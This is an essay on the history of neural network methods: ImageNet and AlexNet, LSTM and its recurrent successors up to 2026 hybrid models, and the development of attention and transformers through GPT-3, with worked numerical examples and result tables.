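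LeCun and Hinton both told this story years after they had won the argument, and the results were less one-sided than their accounts suggest. On three datasets, Farabet and colleagues labelled 79.5%, 78.5% and 67.8% of pixels correctly, against 79.4%, 76.9% and 66.9% for the best earlier methods. A reviewer could fairly have called these improvements small. The gain in speed was much larger, as their system took a second per picture and its rivals took between ten seconds and ten minutes, though they acknowledged that their newer processor might have given them an unfair advantage. When trained on equal amounts of every category, the system also did much better on rare objects. This raised the average accuracy per category on the second dataset from 29.4% to 46.0%, though overall accuracy fell. These results would not have answered a reviewer who objected to learned features as such, because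 that objection did not depend on the results.

*Analysis of Reviews for CVPR 2012* (Khosla, Hoiem and Belongie, 2013) surveyed researchers who had submitted papers and found that most reviewers made a considerable effort, but that a significant minority of reviews were poor, at least in the submitters' view.

CVPR accepted a paper on deep convolutional networks by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber in 2012, so LeCun exaggerates when he now says that nobody could get a neural-network paper into the conference that year. He adds that by 2014 nobody could get in without one. Few people at the 2012 meeting expected that change. Andrej Karpathy, who later led AI at Tesla, wrote up his favourite papers from the meeting in *CVPR 2012 Highlights from Andrej Karpathy* (2012). He begins with a new hand-designed way to describe image patches and calls himself "a big fan" of descriptors of that kind.

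### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li built the dataset that changed this, though she was hardly thinking about neural networks. As a doctoral student, she had put together an earlier image dataset, Caltech-101, checking the pictures herself over several months, and had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied data. In 2007, as a new professor at Princeton, she set out to collect pictures of every kind of object people commonly encounter. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and found candidate pictures with internet searches.

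A few months into the ImageNet project, a mentor told Fei-Fei Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". People doubted that the programs of the day would benefit from so many pictures. Labelling them also looked impossible, because Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that student assistants would need more than 18 years to do it.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut the work to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million images, and paying them used nearly all of the laboratory's money. CVPR accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009, but only as a poster. To attract attention, Li started a yearly contest with 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images.

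Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010. A support vector machine won, with results that Li called only a slight improvement over existing work. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and the winner, another support vector machine, did barely better than the first. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right. Having a hundred times more pictures than Caltech-101 had not greatly improved the standard method, but nobody had entered a deep network, so the competition had not yet tested the effect of more pictures on that approach.

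### Convolutional networks on graphics cards

Other researchers had already put convolutional networks on graphics cards. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard, at Microsoft, ran one about four times as fast as on an ordinary processor. They had to express the calculations as graphics operations, because Nvidia did not announce CUDA, its software for running non-graphics programs on its cards, until late that year.

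Cireşan's group in Switzerland used CUDA to get much larger speed-ups. In 2011 their networks won a contest in recognising German traffic signs. According to Schmidhuber's critique, they made half as many errors as people and a third as many as the nearest competing program, which LeCun had co-written. Schmidhuber uses this result to dispute the claim in LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review of deep learning that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. He is right that the method was winning contests before then, but traffic signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to recognise, so a vision researcher could still doubt that it would work on photographs of dogs and furniture.

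### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, entered the third ImageNet contest in 2012. Their network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The table compares it with LeCun's 1989 network.

| | LeCun's network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 16, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million |
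| Multiplications per image | 64,000 | 832 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | about 1.2 million |
| Hardware | one Sun workstation | two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 weights, a thousandth of AlexNet's total. Most of the increase was in the fully connected layers. By LeCun's count, AlexNet's five convolutional layers had about 3 million weights, or 5% of the total, but did 93% of the multiplications because each layer used the same weights at many positions of its input.

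Krizhevsky and Sutskever also changed some details, using rectified units and a form of contrast normalisation. They enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also used dropout, a new technique from Hinton's group that switches off a random selection of units at each training step. The network has to work without those units, which makes it harder for it to memorise its training pictures. Hinton said in 2012 that they had used all of LeCun's tricks from the previous 20 years, plus dropout.

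The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network had an error of about 18%, which would still have won easily.

Krizhevsky presented the results that October at a conference in Florence. LeCun recalls that the room was packed and that Krizhevsky did not explain what a convolutional network was, although only a handful of people there knew. Li had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact". An unnamed vision researcher told RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* that 2012 felt like "a major tsunami" because they had heard during their doctorate that neural networks did not work and should be avoided.

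Hinton says that the leaders of the field admitted they had been wrong and that everyone switched within a year. By 2015 the error was down to 5%. The switch was much faster than the one to statistical translation, and the contest probably helped. Li's team had set the test, the margin was too large to be luck, and most of the audience used the method that lost.

A follow-up experiment by Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed how much the larger dataset mattered. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they trained a similar network on ImageNet, then retrained only its last layer on Caltech-101. It convincingly beat the best previous results on Caltech-101, where a convolutional network trained with labels alone had reached only 20% accuracy. Caltech-101 had too few images for a network to learn good features from scratch, but enough to train a classifier that used features learned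 from ImageNet.

LeCun's group had worked on rectification, normalisation and unsupervised training to make networks competitive on small datasets. Quoted in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, he says that plenty of data, very large networks and fast computers made all of this moot. That is true of unsupervised training, which AlexNet did without, but less clear for rectification and normalisation, which AlexNet used.

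### Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 network

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network to find out how much a researcher with modern knowledge could have improved it. The original digits were lost, so he used the same number of MNIST images, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The test error was 4.09%, slightly below the original 5.0%.

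He then changed the method but kept the size of the network and the number of training images the same. A modern output layer and a modern rule for adjusting the weights lowered the error to 3.59%. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, with more passes through them, lowered it to 2.19%. Dropout and rectified units, with more passes again, brought it to 1.59%. Rectified units made little difference on their own, so he credits dropout with most of the last step. He also ran the old and new methods on about seven times as many images:

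| Method | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| With modern techniques | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Modern techniques thus removed about 60% of the errors, and using seven times as much data removed a third. Once the techniques were in place, the extra data reduced the errors only from 32 to 24 in about 2,000 digits, which could be chance. Karpathy also chose his changes by looking at the test error, which makes the techniques look slightly better than they are.

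The most useful change, shifting the images, would have been easy in 1989, and so would dropout if anyone had thought of it. Together the changes would have lengthened training from three days to nearly twelve, which was feasible. The 1989 network was therefore limited in good part by what researchers knew, as were the deep networks of logistic units that Glorot and Bengio studied. But Karpathy soon ran out of techniques that helped. Most later inventions only matter in much larger networks, and he concluded that he could not have gone much further in 1989 without a bigger computer.

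Training AlexNet to classify photographs took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, some seven million times as many as the 1989 network. An early-1990s workstation doing 100 million operations a second would have needed about 150 years. A good processor of 2005 might have managed 3 billion a second, so 60 of them could have done the job in a month if the work had divided evenly among them. This would have been expensive and awkward, but a large company could have done it. In 2007, Google considered an even larger job for its language models but decided against it.

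Hinton calls the increase in computing power the deciding factor. A wealthy laboratory, though, could probably have obtained enough computing power before it could have obtained enough labelled photographs. Hardly anyone would have paid to label a million photographs without a service like Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. ImageNet and suitable graphics cards were both available from 2009, but support vector machines won two contests before anyone entered a deep network.

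## Long short-term memory, 1991 to 2026

AlexNet took in pictures of one fixed size, but sentences and recordings vary in length. A recurrent network handles varying lengths by reading a sequence one step at a time and carrying a memory forward. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that can hold on to information for hundreds of steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. It set a record in speech recognition in 2013, and Google used it to replace statistical translation in 2016. The transformer appeared in 2017 and soon displaced LSTM.

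### The memory cell

A simple recurrent network works out its hidden units h at step t from the current input x and from their own previous values:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

The network uses the same weights W and U at every step. To train it, the program treats each step as a layer and runs backpropagation from the last step to the first, so a text of 100 words makes a network 100 layers deep. The error signal vanishes or grows out of control, as it does in other deep networks, and repeating the same weights makes this worse.

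Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis, supervised by Schmidhuber, analysed why error signals shrink or grow as they pass back through a recurrent network. To keep the signal constant, the weight of a unit's connection to itself times the slope of its activation function must be exactly 1. The simplest such unit passes its value back to itself unchanged. It can store a number indefinitely, but it is hard to use. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) points out that the same incoming weight has to let in the input worth storing and keep out everything that comes later. Similarly, the same outgoing weight has to let other units read the stored number at some times and stop it from disturbing them at others.

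Their solution was to add gates, which are logistic units whose outputs, between 0 and 1, multiply whatever passes through. The 1997 cell had an input gate and an output gate. In 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, so that the cell could also clear its contents. Apart from a few extra connections in some versions, this is the cell that later became standard:

input gate: i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)

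forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

output gate: o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)

candidate: g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t−1) + b_g)

cell: c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

output: h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

σ is the logistic function. The gate values in the example below are invented and rounded. The cell stores 0.8 at step 1, blocks the input at step 2, adds a small amount to the stored value and outputs the result at step 3, and replaces the stored value at step 4.

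| Step | Candidate | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell | Output gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | −0.60 | 1 | −0.54 |

The cell update matters most for training because it adds to the cell's old contents instead of passing them through another weight and activation function. On the direct path from one step to the previous one, the backward pass therefore multiplies the error signal only by the forget gate. With a forget gate of 0.99, 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps, whereas all of it remained in the 1997 version, which had no forget gate.

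### Artificial tasks and a quiet reception

All the experiments in the 1997 paper used artificial data. In one, the network read a sequence that began with either x or y, followed by the same 99 symbols each time, and then had to predict a final symbol that matched the first. Ordinary recurrent networks failed even after five million sequences, and they also failed when the delay was only ten steps. LSTM succeeded in all 18 trials, after about 5,000 sequences on average. It also solved a harder task with delays of 1,000 steps and random distracting symbols.

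Recurrent networks were not held back by slow computers in 1991. The successful network had 10,504 weights, and at six operations per weight per step, training it took about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations. An early-1990s workstation doing 100 million operations a second would take about five minutes. The old method had failed even with a thousand times as many examples.

Good results on invented tasks were weak evidence, though. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) reported that the problems in several recent papers were so easy that picking weights at random until the network worked solved them faster than the proposed methods. They designed their own tasks to rule this out. But speech researchers still had no evidence that LSTM would help with speech, and the 1997 paper conceded that existing recurrent networks had no clear practical advantage over an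 ordinary network that looked at a short window of the input.

Most researchers didn't use LSTM at first, although NIPS accepted the 1996 paper and a respected journal published the full account in 1997. It became famous much later. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that by the end of the 2010s, the 1997 paper was getting more citations a year than any other 20th-century computer-science paper.

### Handwriting, 2006 to 2009

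Training a recurrent network on handwriting required the right output at every step, but nobody had marked where each letter began and ended. LeCun's cheque reader had dealt with a similar problem by considering many ways to divide the writing. In 2006 Alex Graves, then Schmidhuber's student, and his colleagues developed connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which removed the need to divide the writing at all.

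At each step the network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank". To read off a word, the program merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks. Over three steps, five sequences produce the word "at":

a a t; a t t; a t blank; a blank t; blank a t

The program adds up the probabilities of all five, and training raises the total without anyone having to identify the correct one. For long sequences, an efficient procedure computes the sum without listing every possibility, much as IBM's translation models summed over word correspondences.

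In 2008 Graves and Schmidhuber, neither of whom knew Arabic, reported 91.4% accuracy on data from an Arabic handwriting contest whose winner had reached 87.2%. In 2009 their LSTM networks won three handwriting contests, in Arabic, Farsi and French. The LSTM cell was already 12 years old, and the wins most likely came when they did because of CTC, which was introduced in 2006.

### Speech, 2013

Speech has the same alignment problem, yet LSTM had little effect there at first. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the results of recurrent networks in speech "disappointing" so far, and noted that deep networks without recurrence did better. They asked whether recurrent networks also needed more layers, with each one reading the output of the layer below. They tested this on TIMIT, the small speech collection on which deep networks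 had first done well:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Wrong speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent units, three layers | 3.7 | 37.6% |
| LSTM, one layer | 3.8 | 23.0% |
| LSTM, three layers, reading forwards only | 3.8 | 19.6% |
| LSTM, three layers, reading in both directions | 3.8 | 18.6% |
| The same, with a second network that predicts the next sound | 4.3 | 17.7% |

The last figure was the best recorded on TIMIT until then. The first four networks are about the same size, so the table separates the effects of their design differences fairly well. Replacing simple units with memory cells halved the errors, and splitting one wide layer into three narrower ones cut them by a fifth. However, Graves and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they trained the simple network without the random noise they added to the LSTM weights, because it failed to learn with noise.

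TIMIT has about three hours of training speech, or 1.1 million frames. Training the fourth network took 124 passes through them, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. A good 2005 processor, at 3 billion operations a second, could have done that in 12 days. The recordings were more than 20 years old. Speech recognition had mainly lacked CTC and stacked LSTM layers, although faster computers must have made it easier to try many designs. Google began using LSTM for voice transcription in 2015.

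### Translation, 2014 to 2016

Translation needed far more computing power. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one LSTM network to read an English sentence and a second to write the French translation. The only link between them was the first network's final memory of 8,000 numbers, which had to represent the whole sentence, whatever its length.

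*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes an LSTM translation system trained on 12 million pairs of sentences, with 348 million French words. The text came from collections that researchers had assembled over decades for statistical translation. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) lists the text available for the same contest, held by the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, including 421 million words from the United Nations and 61 million from the European Parliament.

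The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, a score out of 100 that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Sutskever and colleagues compared their networks with statistical systems:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One LSTM system | 26.2 |
| One LSTM system, reading the English backwards | 30.6 |
| Standard statistical system | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM systems together, reading backwards | 34.8 |
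| Best statistical system in the contest | 37.0 |

Reading the English sentences backwards helped because it put their first words right before the first French words, which gave training some short connections between corresponding words to start from. Distance between words was therefore still a problem for LSTM, though a smaller one. The win over statistical translation was also narrow, since it took five networks and the best statistical system remained ahead. The result was impressive because so little of the system was designed specifically for translation. It had no word tables or separate language model, and it could not write any word outside its list of 80,000.

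By 2016, LSTM networks had a wide lead over phrase-based translation systems. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported, based on human ratings, about 60% fewer errors than Google's existing phrase-based system on several language pairs. The new system also used attention, which let the network writing the translation draw on every word of the original, so the improvement was not due to LSTM alone.

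Each of the 2014 networks took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, nearly five times as many as AlexNet. The 2005 processor would have needed more than 20 years to train one. Sutskever and colleagues needed ten days on eight GPUs, and Google needed about a week on 96. Of LSTM's three successes, only translation was clearly impractical until hardware improved.

### Why the steps could not run in parallel

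The eight GPUs were only 3.7 times as fast as one, processing 6,300 words a second instead of 1,700. Four of them ran one layer each, and the other four computed the output words' probabilities. The second layer could process word 1 while the first was on word 2, but no GPU could start on word 20 until it had finished word 19, because every gate depends on h_(t−1). This holds even in training, when the whole text is available from the start.

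Processing many sentences at once is another way to keep a GPU busy. Sutskever and colleagues used batches of 128. An LSTM layer of the size they used has 8 million weights, so one step for 128 sentences takes about a billion multiplications. A chip that does a trillion multiplications a second takes a millisecond. A chip 100 times as fast takes 10 microseconds, which is about as long as it takes to fetch the weights from memory, so speeding up the arithmetic further gains almost nothing. Larger batches help up to a point, but each batch still produces only one adjustment of the weights.

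Cheaper computing made LSTM practical for translation, but further growth in computing power favoured its replacement, the transformer. An LSTM layer processes a text one word at a time because each step depends on the one before, so it could use only a shrinking share of GPUs' power as they improved. A transformer layer has no such chain of steps, so in training it can process every word of a text at once.

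### Recurrence without the bottleneck

Transformers keep a record of every earlier token, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. The number of operations needed to compare each token with all the others grows with the square of the length. A recurrent network's memory stays the same size, which became more attractive as people started to give language models whole books and code repositories.

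Researchers found that they could keep the additive memory and still train in parallel if the gates depended only on the current input. A program can then compute all the gates at once and combine steps before computing the memory's contents. Suppose step 1 multiplies the memory by 0.5 and adds 1, and step 2 multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. Together they multiply it by 0.4 and add 1. The program can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, processing 1,000 steps in ten rounds. An LSTM can't do this, because the gates of step 2 depend on the output of step 1.

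State-space models reached the same form from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, updates its memory s like this:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

output_t = C_t s_t

A, B and C depend on the current input and act roughly as the forget, input and output gates. "Linear attention" is another name for layers of this general kind. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a linear-attention layer can be rewritten as a recurrent network, so it is fair to call these layers recurrent.

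Hochreiter's group in Linz published its own successor to LSTM, xLSTM, in 2024. One of its two new cells, mLSTM, stores a grid of numbers instead of a single one and drops the gates' dependence on the previous output, which had prevented parallel training in the 1997 design. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with a version of xLSTM built entirely from mLSTM cells. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, and xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer at every compute budget they tried. They explain that a recurrent layer needs fewer operations, so the same compute budget can train a larger model.

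The study is large, but Hochreiter co-wrote it, and both kinds of model used a training recipe designed for xLSTM. The transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design. The biggest run took 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/450 of the compute used for Llama 3.1. A model with a low average loss may still fail to find a particular detail in a long text, the task on which a fixed-size memory should do worst.

### Hybrid models in 2026

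Most developers who use recurrent layers therefore mix them with attention. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) describes how recurrent layers keep track of a long text efficiently, while occasional attention layers retrieve exact details. The usual ratio is three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Qwen's largest open model, Qwen3.8, has 2.4 trillion weights and 92 layers, of which 69 are recurrent. These recurrent layers have a forget gate, like an LSTM's, and also erase what the memory held under a label before writing something new under it.

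According to Qwen3.8's published dimensions, an attention layer stores 2,048 numbers for each token, while a recurrent layer stores about 2.1 million in total, regardless of the text's length. The recurrent layer therefore needs more memory for texts shorter than about 1,024 tokens and less for longer ones. At the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens, it needs 1/256 as much.

The best count of how widely developers use such designs comes from Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 releases with published architectures. Hybrids made up none of the six from 2022 and 2023, nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. But they count any mixture of mechanisms as a hybrid, including two kinds of attention. Only nine of the 17 hybrids from 2026 have recurrent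 layers, a third of the 27 releases, and six of those nine are Qwen models. Five of the 11 strong open models that they compared in September also have recurrent layers, and all 11 keep some form of attention.

Recurrence is therefore common in open models but not the default. The figures also leave out the strongest closed models, whose makers don't publish their architectures. Developers have also moved in different directions. MiniMax, a Chinese company, built hybrids with recurrent layers, returned to full attention for its M2 model, and then combined full attention with sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens when processing each token. Moonshot kept its recurrent layers and cut back on attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. K3.1 Pro, released in November,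 has the same number of each, but its attention layers are now sparse and use at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token.

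## Attention and the transformer, 1991 to 2026

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a system for translation. It replaces an LSTM's chain of steps with attention, an operation through which each word takes information directly from the other words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported record scores. In October 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues) called the transformer the de facto standard for language.

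That delay of at most three years hardly counts as neglect. A case for neglect has to start earlier, with a network using similar mathematics that Schmidhuber described in 1991, or later, with the decision to make transformers thousands of times larger.

### Queries, keys and values

In self-attention, every word in a text has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network calculates each list by multiplying the numbers that currently represent the word by a grid of learned weights. A key works like the label on a file and a value like the file's contents, while a query is a search through the labels. For a whole text, the formula is

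Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one word per row, and d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Take the text "Anna hurt herself", with invented numbers and keys of four entries, so that √d is 2. The query for "herself" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The network updates "herself" in four steps:

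1. Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the products to get a score.
2. Divide each score by 2.
3. Raise e to the power of each result, then divide by the total to get the weights.
4. Take the average of the values, using those weights.

| Word | Key | Score | Score / 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
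| hurt | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
| herself | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 2 |

The output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.24 × 2, or about 7.1, so most of the new information about "herself" comes from "Anna". In a real network, each value is a list of numbers, and the same three weights apply to every entry.

Step 2 keeps the network trainable. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent with variance 1, the scores have variance d. Without this step, when the keys are long, one score would usually be far above the rest and take nearly all the weight, and small changes to the other scores would have almost no effect. Training would stall for the same reason it does with a logistic unit on the flat end of its curve.

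A single weighted average also blurs information from different words. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight sets of queries, keys and values in parallel in every layer, with each vector having 64 entries. In their tests, a model with a single large set scored 0.9 BLEU points lower than the best arrangement.

Attention compares words without regard to their order, so the transformer adds a pattern of sines and cosines, different for each position, to the numbers representing each word. After attention, a small network with one hidden layer of 2,048 rectified units processes each position separately. The transformer also adds the input of each of these two stages to that stage's output. This gives the error signal a direct path back through the layers, much as the LSTM's memory cell gives it a direct path back through time.

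The 2017 model had six such layers to process the original sentence and six to produce the translation. The translation layers give zero weight to later words, so in training the model can predict every word of a known translation at once, without using any word to predict itself. When translating new text, it still has to produce one word at a time.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every word with every other takes about n²d operations per layer, where n is the number of words and d is now the length of the list that represents each word. A recurrent layer takes about nd², because it multiplies d numbers by a d × d grid of weights at each step. Which is cheaper depends on the length of the text. For d = 512, the size Vaswani and colleagues used in their smaller model:

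| Words | Attention, operations | Recurrence, operations | Attention, steps in sequence | Recurrence, steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 1 | 50 |
| 512 | 134 million | 134 million | 1 | 512 |
| 8,192 | 34 billion | 2.1 billion | 1 | 8,192 |

For a long sentence of 50 words, attention takes a tenth as much computation as recurrence. For 8,192 words it takes 16 times as much, but a GPU with enough cores may still finish it sooner because it can compare all the pairs of words at the same time. Attention also connects the first word to the last in a single step, while in a recurrent layer an error signal has to pass through every word in between.

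The table leaves out the rest of the transformer layer. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that a layer of width d normally has 12d² weights, so the comparisons take as much computation as everything else only when the text reaches 12d tokens. That is about 6,000 tokens for the 2017 model and 120,000 for one with d = 10,000. As models became wider, comparing every pair of tokens therefore took a smaller share of the computation at any given text length.

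### Fast-weight networks

In an ordinary network, the weights stay fixed after training. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, that keeps changing the weights of a second, "fast" network as input arrives. At each step, the slow network produces two lists of numbers. The program multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and adds the products to the fast weights, which serve as a short-term memory.

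Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that this is almost the same calculation as attention without the softmax. In the example above, dropping the softmax and the division by 2 gives an output of 4 × 10 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 44. A fast-weight network arrives at 44 differently. It multiplies each key by its value and adds up the results as it reads:

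10 × (2, 1, 0, 0) + 0 × (0, 1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1, 0) = (20, 12, 2, 0)

It then multiplies the total by the query: 20 × 2 + 12 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 44. The memory is four numbers here and would still be four after a million words. This shortcut fails with the softmax because the program needs each word's separate score to compute the exponentials, so a standard transformer has to keep every key and value.

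The small memory has a price. Keys with d entries can point in at most d directions that don't overlap, so once a text has more words than that, looking up one word also returns parts of others. Schlag and colleagues reduced the problem with a correction rule that goes back to Widrow and Hoff in 1960:

new weights = old weights + β × (new value − value now stored under the key) × key

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace with the new one. The recurrent layers in Qwen3.8 use a similar rule.

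Schmidhuber is thus right that the mathematics of linear attention dates from the early 1990s, but that does not mean he had invented the transformer. The 1991 network used its input directly where a transformer has a separate query, and it lacked the softmax, the parallel attention heads and the many layers. It is closer to the recurrent layers in today's hybrid models than to the standard transformer. There is also little sign that it influenced the transformer. The later version of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) cites 40 works, none of them about fast weights, and Schlag and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others with pointing out the relation between fast weights and attention.

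### Attention as an add-on

The transformer's attention mechanism comes from work on recurrent neural networks for translation, which had to fit a whole sentence into one fixed-size memory. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the part of the network that produces the translation use a weighted mix of information from all the words of the original.

Attention improved machine translation immediately and by a large margin. According to *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (2015), it raised the score of an English-to-French system of fixed size from 17.8 to 28.5 BLEU, and a larger vocabulary brought the score to 34.1. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), Luong, Pham and Manning used a version that looks at only some of the original words at a time, and gained 5.0 BLEU points over systems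 without attention when translating between English and German. Google built attention into its public translation service in 2016, two years after the first paper.

Researchers were also already trying to remove recurrence. The translation systems ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (2017) used convolutional layers, which can process all the words at once, but connecting distant words takes several layers. Other researchers had applied attention within a single text for reading comprehension and summarisation, but usually alongside a recurrent network, so the remaining step was to use attention alone.

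### Results and reviews in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on data from the 2014 translation contest, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. In the table below, an ensemble is a group of networks that translate together.

| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training operations, German | Training operations, French |
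|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM network, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In translation into German, even the smaller transformer beat every earlier system after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs. In translation into French, the smaller model scored below all the other systems in the table. The larger one, trained for three and a half days, beat every single network but not the best ensemble. A later version of the table gives the larger model a French score of 41.8. The operation counts are rough because Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by an assumed speed for each GPU.

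The transformer appeared about as soon as its parts were ready. Attention and Adam, a training rule that adapts the step size for each weight, date from 2014. Adding a layer's input to its output became popular in 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps each layer's numbers in a steady range, appeared in 2016. The training text was available by 2014. AlexNet's two graphics cards managed about 10¹² operations a second in 2012. At that rate, the smaller transformer would have taken five or six weeks to train, which is slow but possible if it fitted in their memory. But the team also tried what the paper calls "countless model variants", which would have been impractical at six weeks each.

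The NIPS reviewers of *Attention is All you Need* (2017) readily saw its value. In the published reviews, the first reviewer called it "a clear accept" and "already the talk of the community", and reported that many people were trying to reproduce the results. This reviewer also spent a lot of time reimplementing the model, and found that training failed with the simple gradient descent that worked for LSTMs. The second wanted significance tests and separate results for long sentences, to check that shorter paths between words helped. The third mainly wanted more detail. The first thought none of the techniques "strikingly novel", while the second called the architecture entirely novel. None of the three objected to attention on principle, whereas reviewers had objected on principle to statistics in translation and to learned features in vision.

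Vaswani and colleagues recorded only technical doubts. They worried that averaging over positions loses detail, and suggested that very long texts might need attention restricted to nearby words. Because shorter keys made translations worse, they also suspected that multiplying queries by keys was too simple a way to compare words. They planned to try images, audio and video, but Noam Shazeer later joked that he might have worried more about the order of the authors' names if he had known how famous the paper would become, which suggests that they did not foresee how far the idea would go.

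### From GPT to GPT-3

OpenAI dropped the half of the transformer that reads the sentence to be translated and trained the other half to predict the next token of ordinary text. The first GPT had 117 million weights in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The architecture changed little, but GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

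People may have underestimated how much size alone would improve the transformer. In a 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy recalls that around 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. He credits the GPT-3 paper with showing that one kind of model would get better at many practical tasks if people simply trained a bigger one. His recollection is good evidence of a change in outlook, but not that anyone rejected the transformer, which did not exist in 2011.

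The two years from GPT to GPT-3 are too short to count as neglect. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cite two projects, OpenAI's GPT-3 and one at Google, that had trained transformers with over 100 billion weights by 2020. GPT-3 was also roughly in line with earlier growth in computation. Training it took about 280 times as many operations as training the ensemble of LSTM networks Google had built for French in 2016, and doubling every six months for four years gives a factor of 256. However, most researchers could not have paid for such an experiment, whatever they thought of it.

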